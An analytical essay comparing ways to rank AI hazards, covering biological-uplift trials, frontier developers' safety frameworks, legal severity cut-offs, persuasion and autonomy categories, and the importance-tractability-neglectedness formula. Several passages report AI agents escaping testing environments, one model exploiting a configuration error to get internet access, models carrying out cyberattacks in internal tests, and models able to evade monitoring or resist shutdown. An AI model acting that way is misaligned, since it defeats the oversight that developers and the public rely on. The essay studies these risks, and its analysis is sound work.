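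The models had given many of the others bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% could be too high, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, part of the null result seems to come from errors that newer models no longer make, so it is weaker evidence about those models.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial using 2026 models. The closest substitutes are Anthropic's trials, which score written protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that experts' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures have no published uncertainty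 intervals, so the rise and the dip may both be due to chance. With Mythos Preview, no plan was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

### Why there is a cyber figure and no biological one

Anterola and colleagues set out to apply the same method to cyberattacks and biology. They estimated $67.9 billion a year for cyberattacks, but assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm per success for biology, where they concluded that they couldn't yet set a defensible threshold.

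| Input | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and past success rates | crime surveys and breach reports | no usable record |
| Test of a whole attack | simulated company network | none that outsiders can repeat |
| Harm per success | costs of past breaches | hypothetical |
| AI's effect on each stage | published expert estimates | no published set |

They name two missing pieces of evidence. The first is a key risk indicator that covers the whole chain, that the wider field trusts, and that is still hard enough to tell models apart. Each existing test fails at least one of these requirements. For example, the virology test can still tell models apart but covers only one stage, while leading models have already reached the ceiling on written questions about planning. No test directly measures the last physical stage.

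The second is a set of expert estimates, with uncertainty ranges, of how much AI changes each stage, especially the hands-on stages. Earlier work provides parts of this. A 2024 RAND exercise compared teams with and without AI, but scored whole plans rather than separate stages. SaferAI's estimates go stage by stage, but only for cyberattacks. A consortium led by the safety organisation FAR.AI is now working on a method for biology.

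Anterola and colleagues sketch the rule they would use once the estimates exist. Stronger safeguards would apply if the simulation's 90th-percentile estimate was that AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by more than a set amount, for example 2. With that threshold, a 10% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate would be enough to trigger them.

Such a rule is stricter when uncertainty is greater. The novice trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 illustrates this, although it covers too few stages for the rule to apply to it. If the uncertainty around the estimate is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its 90th percentile is about 2.1. That would be high enough to trigger stronger safeguards even though the trial found no significant effect, whereas a larger trial with the same central estimate would not trigger them.

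### A 500-fold range

Declining to publish a figure is reasonable when no data could correct it. Governments still have to decide where biological attacks belong among their priorities, and they can do some of that with a range. Take the two probabilities from the 2025 survey, 0.3% and 1.5% a year. For deaths, take the 100,000 at which the survey's event begins and an illustrative upper figure of 10 million. Expected deaths per year are then:

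| Annual probability | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |

The largest figure in this table is 500 times the smallest. The death toll contributes a factor of 100 and probability a factor of 5, so most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how bad an epidemic would be, rather than about how much AI changes the chance of an attack.

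That depends on which probabilities are used. The 0.3% and 1.5% are medians, which don't show how much individual forecasters disagree. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasters gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. With those figures, expected deaths range from 5 to 100,000, and probability becomes the larger source of spread. The range of estimates narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about facts that research can establish.

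If a planner needs a single number, the middle of the range is a poor choice. Someone who finds all six cells equally plausible should use their average, 33,300 deaths a year, and three-quarters of that comes from the bottom-right cell. (Epidemic losses may be fat-tailed, in which case even 10 million is too low a ceiling.)

The ranking can be clear even when the range is wide. A rival hazard with at most 200 expected deaths a year ranks below biological attacks in every cell. A rival with 2,000 expected deaths would tie with biological attacks if the epidemic killed about 667,000 people at a probability of 0.3%, or about 133,000 at 1.5%. If officials believe the likely toll is above 667,000, biological attacks rank first at either probability, and if they believe it is below 133,000, the rival does. The choice between the two probabilities affects the order only for tolls in between.

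One hazard can be clearly worse than another even when their ranges of expected harm overlap. Suppose two kinds of biological attack would cause equally severe epidemics, but one is twice as likely. Their ranges of expected deaths overlap almost completely because both are wide for the same reason, the unknown death toll of such an epidemic. Yet the more likely attack is worse whatever that toll is. Analysts should therefore compare hazards under the same assumptions before they compare the ends of their ranges.

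### Precaution or a low score

People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Some think biological uplift should score low until somebody demonstrates it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the studies then available as nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods. The novice trial gave sceptics further evidence, because most forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated it the most, with a median prediction of 40% for the AI group. Precaution also has drawbacks, since models with strict safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions.

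The opposing view is that thin evidence is a reason to act early. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. A trial co-author, writing for METR (2026), points out that four leading models came out during the trial and that safeguards probably take months to build. A developer that waited for proof of uplift before building safeguards would probably lack them for months after getting that proof.

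The sceptics are right that a score should follow the evidence. If officials would give biological uplift a high score whether or not the trial found an effect, there was no point in running it. But a low score needs evidence too, and this trial would probably have missed a doubling of the risk.

Safeguards can be justified without a high score. Experts in the 2025 survey estimated that, in a world where AI helps half of non-experts, safeguards would cut the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. At the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths, that averts 850 expected deaths a year. If the experts overstated the benefit tenfold, safeguards would still avert 85. It seems better to report an honest, wide estimate and base the level of caution on the cost of acting than to inflate the score, which would distort every comparison with other hazards.

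How long a developer can reasonably wait for better evidence depends on how it releases the model. METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year and accepting some extra risk in between, provided the chance of misuse is low and the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards. A developer that has published a model's weights can't tighten safeguards on copies it no longer controls.

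## How developers and lawmakers choose which capabilities to track

AI developers mostly track a capability only if it meets every one of a set of criteria, rather than computing an overall score for each hazard. Lawmakers do something similar when they write a list of risks, or a minimum number of casualties, into a rule. A tracked capability gets regular testing and, once a model is good enough at it, stronger safeguards. A capability that doesn't meet the criteria may get neither, so their wording matters a lot.

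### OpenAI's five tests

The clearest set of tests is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. To become a "tracked category", a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
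- **Severe:** some plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have produced the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

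OpenAI can make a capability a "research category" if it does not meet one of its criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI studies these capabilities in the hope of measuring them better.

OpenAI has published its decisions but no test-by-test grades. Most of the entries below are therefore a judgement, based on its stated reasons and on the evidence about each hazard:

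| Test | Biological weapons | Cyber offence | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a novice makes a known pathogen | Yes: automated attacks on defended systems | Unclear: the route from changed opinions to mass casualties is indirect | Yes for automated AI research, less clear for self-replication |
| Measurable | Partly: hands-on help is hard to test | Yes: simulated networks | Partly: experiments measure beliefs, not harm | Partly: skill is easier to test than intent |
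| Severe | Yes | Yes, for infrastructure | Doubtful for any one campaign | Yes, if humans can't regain control |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Yes, in speed and scale | Partly: propaganda is old, cheap tailoring is new | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes for a blackout, less so for fraud | Mostly no: the harm builds slowly | Possibly irremediable |
| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Tracked | Not tracked | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication in research |

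This method avoids the faulty arithmetic of risk matrices because it doesn't multiply or average grades. It also lets critics challenge one test at a time, so someone who thinks OpenAI is wrong about persuasion can say which row is wrong and why.

The drawback is that strength on one test can't make up for weakness on another. Nuclear weapons are only a research category. One of OpenAI's reasons is that the physical barriers are high, since a bomb needs fissile material and specialized equipment. That is a reason to think an attack unlikely. Another is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the capability is. (OpenAI does still build its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons.)

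Requiring a capability to pass five tests also gives OpenAI five chances to wrongly exclude it. Suppose a capability is dangerous enough to track, and OpenAI has a 90% chance of judging it correctly on each test. If the errors are independent, the capability has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of passing all five. Errors in practice are probably correlated, which would make the figure higher, but a screen like this will still tend to leave out dangers that people don't yet understand well.

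The fixed 2021 baseline in the "net new" test is a good idea because it catches small increases that build up from one model to the next. Twenty releases that each made an attack 10% easier would together make it 6.7 times easier (1.1²⁰).

OpenAI may relax its safeguards, though, if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

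### From a category to a threshold

Once OpenAI tracks a category, it sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. "Critical" means that a model creates a new kind of danger, such as by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen as bad as the worst known ones.

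Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI fixes the pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

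OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber offence. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while many other jobs waited until they could meet the new requirements.

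On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's first Critical rating. The rating means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI said in August that its approach had to go beyond its existing framework, which it planned to revise. In November it still used the 2025 categories, rating GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber offence and High for biology and self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* notes.

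OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organized by stage of development rather than by hazard. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI monitors everything its frontier research models do. It also reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

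These controls apply to the most capable models, whatever category of risk they pose. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI was still writing the rules for this in September.

The change makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because the agents did their damage during training and testing, and screening is most useful when the main decision is whether to release a model. Even with rules for the whole frontier, developers and lawmakers still need the list of tracked categories, because somebody has to decide what the safety review should look for.

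### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Developers with similar models have chosen different capabilities to track. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three developers and found that Anthropic had none. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had described sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but had not yet decided on a threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

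That doesn't seem to have changed over the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but no new one for cyber offence.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its generally available models that block most cyber work. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

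The missing threshold may make little practical difference for now, because attackers are affected by the safeguards that exist today, not by a promise to add some later. But without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell which test result would oblige Anthropic to keep its safeguards, and the company could loosen them without breaking a stated rule.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a cyber threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

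OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describe what would happen as a result. A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies would get a High rating from OpenAI. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how attackers and defenders would behave. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could be over one threshold and under the other.

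Google DeepMind's version is closer to the quantity that matters, but it is much harder to check. Checking it requires a risk model like the one behind the dollar estimates for Mythos Preview, and the threshold doesn't define "severe" with a number.

Vague wording is common in developers' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

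Those scores measure what companies put in writing, not what they do. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk models, so the team's criteria probably favour companies that share that approach. Even so, most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which exposes a real weakness of screening, because tests can only assess the candidates that somebody proposes.

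### A score from 1 to 64

One of the twelve companies scores each hazard from 1 to 64 based on likelihood, severity and observability, according to its framework as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. The range is consistent with multiplying three grades from 1 to 4, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Engineers use a similar product, the risk priority number, to rank the ways a machine can fail.

If the company does multiply, the scale is coarser than it looks, because three grades from 1 to 4 can produce only 16 different scores, with none between 48 and 64.

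Multiplying the grades also pushes rare catastrophes down the list, as it does in a risk matrix. In engineering, harms that are harder to spot usually get higher observability grades. On that scale, a hypothetical engineered epidemic might get 1 for likelihood, 4 for severity and 2 for observability, for a score of 8. A hypothetical slow influence campaign might get 3, 2 and 4, for a score of 24. The campaign would rank far above the epidemic even if the epidemic had a thousand times the expected deaths.

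Observability matters because people can't respond to harm they haven't noticed, but it isn't a separate component of expected harm. If harm grows because it goes unnoticed, a good severity estimate should already include the extra damage, so giving observability its own third grade counts that damage twice.

The choice of method affects how much priority a company gives persuasion. Its effects are hard to see, which raises its score under this formula and moves it up one company's list. The related difficulty of testing for those effects in advance counts against persuasion under OpenAI's "measurable" criterion and helps to keep it off OpenAI's list.

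### The legal lists and cut-offs

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory can't drop one of these risks because it doesn't meet the company's own criteria for which risks to track.

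OpenAI therefore has two lists. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets European and Californian law, covers all four of the EU's risks. Its Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for the company's own decisions about the most serious dangers, leaves out persuasion.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic harm with numerical thresholds. Anterola and colleagues give the same cut-off for both laws, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar for "severe" harm, at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

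The cut-offs also implicitly equate human harm with very different amounts of money. The state figures work out at $20 million per casualty ($1 billion ÷ 50). OpenAI's come to about $100 million per person, if "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. The expert panel's scale of catastrophe implied $100,000 per death. A hazard that mostly causes financial loss, such as fraud, therefore counts as much more severe relative to a lethal one on the panel's scale than on OpenAI's.

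A severity cut-off leaves open how likely the harm has to be. OpenAI's summary of its legal duties refers to "foreseeable and material" risks, which could mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. California's cut-off also applies only to single incidents, so ten attacks that each killed or injured 40 people would not reach it, although they would harm 400 people in total.

SB 53 also gives legal force to the lists that companies write for themselves. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines give companies an incentive to promise less, because they would then have fewer commitments to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

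### Whether to track persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. It said the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It still bans using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations and supports laws on labelling AI-made content.

The strongest argument for no longer tracking persuasion is that its risk is hard to measure. Researchers can measure how far a conversation with a model moves someone's opinion, but no one knows how large a shift in an experiment would correspond to severe real-world harm, so any threshold would be close to arbitrary. Persuasion is also hard to separate from useful skills, because a model that explains vaccine safety well to a nervous parent is being persuasive.

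OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in the legal framework because it has to, but calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no table of risk levels, although it has one for each of the other three categories. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand. An influence operation needs many accounts and messages, which a company can look for on its own service. This monitoring doesn't work for models with public weights.

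The case for tracking persuasion is that harm matters even when it is diffuse. If AI-written messages convinced 300,000 people to refuse a treatment and one in a thousand died as a result, 300 people would die, six times the figure in the state laws. But the deaths would be spread over many months and hospitals, and there would probably be no way to connect any one of them to a message. A test that looks for one sudden event would miss all of these deaths, though an expected-harm calculation would include them.

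OpenAI gives priority to sudden or irreversible harms, which is sensible because slow harms leave time to react. This reasoning holds only if people notice the slow harms and can undo them. A country can correct a false rumour about a bank, for example, but it can't easily rerun an election if it discovers the harm two years later.

Much of the disagreement depends on what limits propagandists today. If their main problem is reaching an audience, a more persuasive model changes little, and monitoring accounts is the right response. But developers should test models for persuasiveness before release if propagandists mainly struggle to write things that people believe. The evidence so far shows clear effects in experiments but little widespread manipulation outside them. This fits the first explanation somewhat better, though it doesn't rule out the second for future models. Making persuasion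 one of OpenAI's research categories would have been a reasonable compromise, since the company created them for capabilities that it can't yet measure rigorously.

### Whether to track autonomy

OpenAI has split up its former autonomy category. It tracks self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because it thinks the risk is distinct and may be impossible to remedy, and because it has separate tests for it. The Critical threshold for self-improvement depends partly on how fast research is moving. OpenAI made two other abilities research categories because it judged their threat models too immature for full tracking. One is a model's ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is its ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown.

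It is also unclear what to count as harm. Epidemics are naturally measured in deaths and cybercrime in money, but loss of control could mean anything from a deleted database to human extinction. In a report for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of the term. The EU Code's definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, while the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, uses the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. An agent that escaped briefly could count under the Code's definition but not under the expert review's.

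Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They derived these degrees by placing 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence, with economic impact as a proxy.

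Measuring severity in money lets very different scenarios share one chart, but it distorts the extremes. The severity axis runs from 0 to 100, with $1.4 billion at 62 and $555 trillion at 100. Those values fit a logarithmic scale, on which losses grow roughly thirtyfold with every ten points, so a score of 90 is far worse than a score of 80.

The top of the scale, $555 trillion, is also too low if it is supposed to represent extinction, because it comes to less than $70,000 for each of about 8 billion people. The state laws imply $20 million per casualty, which would make the figure nearly 300 times larger. Other outcomes have no obvious dollar value. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment, in which people gradually lose influence over their own future, because it was too uncertain for their method. Some researchers consider disempowerment one of the main reasons to worry about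 AI autonomy.

The report doesn't estimate likelihood either. Stix and colleagues argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, but they give no timeframe, so the claim can't be compared with a five-year estimate for a pandemic.

Developers have mostly graded autonomy in words. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for models that tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). One reason was that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

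Anthropic's Risk Report supports its assessment of misalignment with a series of claims, such as the claim that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. Readers can see from these claims where the argument could fail, but probabilities expressed in words are difficult to combine. If a disaster requires two independent failures that are each "unlikely", a reader who takes the word to mean 5% gets a probability of 0.25%, while one who takes it to mean 30% gets 9%, which is 36 times as high.

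OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for loss of control, based on what a model can do. A tier 2 model works about as well as an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. Testing which tier a model meets is easier than measuring its expected harm, though OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers don't measure whether a model would try to escape or how much damage it would do.

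Sceptics can fairly object that a formal threshold based on the ability to work for days without supervision would catch nearly every good agent, because customers are paying for that ability. Stix and colleagues also worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise alarms over minor incidents, and that the public will then stop taking the subject seriously.

The counterargument is that autonomy affects every other hazard. A model that can get round monitoring also weakens the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, and OpenAI warns that such a model could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 escapes by its agents from testing environments. These small escapes don't show how likely a disastrous one is, but they make it hard to argue that the danger is too speculative to track.

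A developer can reduce the risks of autonomy without first choosing a unit for measuring harm. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever it rates a model High or Critical in any tracked category, so a High rating for cyber capability also leads to checks on the model's autonomy. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where an organization deploys a model, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a company can refuse to give an agent the password to its payment system without knowing how large the expected loss is.

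## Importance, tractability and neglectedness as a formula

Many funders use importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) to judge where their next $1 million would do the most good, which a list of tracked capabilities does little to show. The three criteria began as headings on a checklist and were only later defined precisely enough to multiply.

### From a checklist to definitions

In May 2012 GiveWell, which recommends charities, complained that most large foundations picked their causes "from the heart" and became systematic only afterwards. Its own criteria included a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, and too few businesses, voters or other donors who would close that gap anyway.

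The same month, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, reduced the choice to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". Global catastrophic risks became one of four priorities. Of 82 foundations GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats and none on any other such risk apart from climate change.

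By the end of 2013, *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, had borrowed three names from GiveWell Labs: important, tractable and uncrowded. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, used much the same three headings, but admitted that he could judge them only roughly and couldn't fully separate them. For example, a policy area with many gaps in existing work may also be easier to change.

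80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* then rated causes from 1 to 5 on each factor. Global health got 2 for importance, 5 for tractability and 3 for uncrowdedness, while research policy got 3, 3.5 and 3. Global health ranks higher if the scores are added (10 to 9.5), but research policy ranks higher if they are multiplied (31.5 to 30). 80,000 Hours had warned that the numbers didn't correspond to any scale, so neither ranking means much. Ordinal grades cause the same problem in a risk matrix.

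Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, supplied the missing definitions. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derived a formula for research problems, with terms that resembled the three factors. He gave a more general version in a talk, *Prospecting for Gold* (Cotton-Barratt, 2016). 80,000 Hours rebuilt its method along these lines in early 2017, as described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

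### Deriving the formula

Let I be the value of solving a whole problem, and let p(R) be the share of it that people solve with total resources R. The work so far is worth I × p(R), so one more unit of resources adds

marginal value = I × dp/dR

where dp/dR is the extra share solved per extra unit. Multiplying and dividing by R gives

I × dp/dR = I × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R)

The three factors are importance, tractability (the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources) and neglectedness, which falls as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt prefers to call neglectedness "uncrowdedness", because people sometimes say "neglected" when they mean that a problem deserves more money.

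Suppose a problem would do 100 units of harm if nobody worked on it, and $50 million has been spent on it so far. Spending another 10%, or $5 million, would solve a further 1% of the problem.

| Factor | Unit | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | harm averted per 1% of the problem solved | 1 |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness | % more resources per extra $1 million | 2 |
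| Product | harm averted per extra $1 million | 0.2 |

The percentages cancel and leave harm averted per dollar. A direct check gives the same answer, since $5 million averts 1 unit.

Cotton-Barratt calls this step mathematically trivial, since it only adds terms that cancel, but defends it because the separate pieces are easier to interpret and measure. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that the identity holds whatever the returns look like, so by itself it implies nothing about how future work will go. Anyone who ranks problems by importance and spending alone has to assume something about tractability.

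### Why spending becomes a simple divisor

The usual assumption is that tractability stays the same as spending grows. If R × dp/dR equals a constant b, then dp/dR = b/R, and the share solved is

p(R) = a + b × ln R

where a is another constant. These are logarithmic returns. Every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. The marginal value is I × b/R, and if b is the same for two problems, a funder can compare them by dividing importance by spending.

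A logarithmic curve can't hold at every level of spending, because it falls below zero when spending is low and eventually passes 100% as spending rises. At best it describes the middle of that range.

People tend to take the best opportunities first, which explains why returns diminish but not why they should diminish logarithmically. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt offers a reason based on ignorance. Imagine a research problem that yields nothing until spending reaches some threshold, at which point it is completely solved. Someone who knows only that the threshold lies between x and y, and can't guess its order of magnitude, might spread their probability evenly over a logarithmic scale. Their chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

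ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points. The next $1 million adds 1.4 points when spending is $10 million and 0.14 points when it is $100 million, so a tenfold rise in spending cuts the gain about tenfold.

Those chances apply before any work begins. If the money has been spent and the problem remains unsolved, the threshold must lie in the rest of the range. The next $1 million then has a 2.1% chance of success after $10 million of failure and a 0.43% chance after $100 million. That is roughly a fivefold drop, whereas dividing by spending would give a tenfold drop, so in this case it undervalues the crowded problem.

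The model suits one-off puzzles but fits badly when people know roughly what a job will cost, such as giving every child a laptop. The returns on such a job are close to linear until it is finished, and past spending hardly affects how much the next dollar achieves.

### A large problem and a small one

Here is the problem from the earlier example beside a smaller one, with logarithmic returns and equal tractability:

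| | Large problem | Small problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody acts | 100 | 20 |
| Spent so far | $50 million | $4 million |
| Harm ÷ millions spent | 2 | 5 |
| Harm averted by the next $1 million | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The small problem does a fifth of the harm, yet extra money does 2.5 times as much good there.

The small problem loses this advantage as its funding grows. Once it has received $10 million, its ratio is 20 ÷ 10 = 2, the same as the large problem's. From then on, a funder should split new money five to one in favour of the large problem. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the small problem has higher marginal priority because it should get the next $6 million, and the large problem has higher absolute priority because it should get most of the total. An individual foundation usually needs to know marginal priority, while a society dividing all its resources needs to know absolute priority.

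According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding. If the two fields were equally tractable, an extra dollar for tuberculosis research would avert about 12.5 times as many deaths as an extra dollar for cancer research.

### When the first dollars achieve little

The order can reverse if a problem needs a lot of groundwork. Saulius Šimčikas, in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes what the first people to work on a cause are up against. They have no earlier knowledge to build on, they may have to start an organisation staffed entirely by beginners, and they must persuade supporters to care about something unfamiliar. Progress may then follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. One such curve, with R in millions of dollars, is

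p(R) = R² ÷ (R² + 50²)

which reaches 50% at $50 million. Suppose both problems follow it. At $50 million the large problem is on a steep part of the curve, where another $1 million solves about 1% of it and averts 1 unit of harm. At $4 million the small problem is still near the bottom. Another $1 million solves about 0.3% of it and averts only 0.06 units. The large problem is now the better choice by a factor of about 16.

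The formula still works here if the funder measures tractability at current spending. Tractability is then about 40 times higher for the large problem, which outweighs the small problem's 2.5-fold lead on importance and neglectedness combined. A funder who assumed that the two problems were equally tractable would wrongly rank the small one first.

Looking only at the next $1 million can also make a funder give up on a problem too soon. Spending $46 million on the small problem would bring it to the halfway point and avert 9.9 units, or 0.21 per $1 million, more than three times the rate for the first $1 million. The large problem would still be the better use of $46 million in this example, but a funder facing a curve like this should generally compare whole programmes.

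It isn't clear how common such curves are. Nobody could have developed a Covid-19 vaccine and distributed it to billions of people for $2 million, so doubling a budget of $1 million would have achieved almost nothing by itself. But Coefficient Giving reports that the first dollars in a neglected field can be especially effective. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation. Early work can also show later funders what is worth trying, and a curve of problems solved per dollar leaves out this benefit.

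### Adding points

80,000 Hours turns the formula into a points system in which two extra points mean a factor of ten. As with the UK register's logarithmic grades, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the factors. These are some of the values it uses, with years of healthy life as the measure of importance:

| Points | Healthy years saved annually by solving it | Annual spending | Share solved by doubling direct effort |
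|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 million | $100,000 or less | – |
| 8 | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 0 | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

A problem with 12 points for importance, 8 for neglectedness and 6 for tractability scores 26. These scores correspond to an estimate that another $10 million would solve 10% of the problem and save 10 million healthy years, or one year per dollar. A problem that scores 22 would yield one year per $100.

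The 2.5-fold advantage in the earlier example is worth only 0.8 points. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of 3 points or less (a factor of up to about 32) as a close call, so by that standard the two problems tie. That threshold seems about right for estimates this rough, and it means the method is useful mainly for finding very large differences.

Some of those differences come from the choice of measure. 80,000 Hours gives a problem 14 points if solving it would save a billion healthy years of life annually, or if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 1%. It describes such exchange rates as extremely uncertain. Someone who thought the 1% cut was worth 100 times as much would give it 4 more points, enough to turn a tie into what 80,000 Hours considers a fairly reliable lead.

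Coefficient Giving weights the factors unequally, with significantly more weight on importance than a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability. The formula doesn't allow for such weights, since a tenfold difference in any factor changes the result tenfold. But giving tractability less weight makes sense if estimates of it are mostly noise. Halving its weight on the points scale treats an estimated tenfold difference as about threefold, which may be closer to the real difference. Coefficient Giving says causes can look intractable in year two and tractable by year five, and cites its early support for the campaign to build more housing in American cities as an example.

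### Counting the same fact twice

Raters can easily count neglectedness twice by defining tractability as the share of a problem that another $1 million would solve. In the example with equal tractability, that share is 0.2% for the large problem and 2.5% for the small one, a 12.5-fold gap that exists only because the small problem has had so much less money. Multiplying by neglectedness counts this gap again and raises the small problem's advantage from 2.5-fold to about 31-fold.

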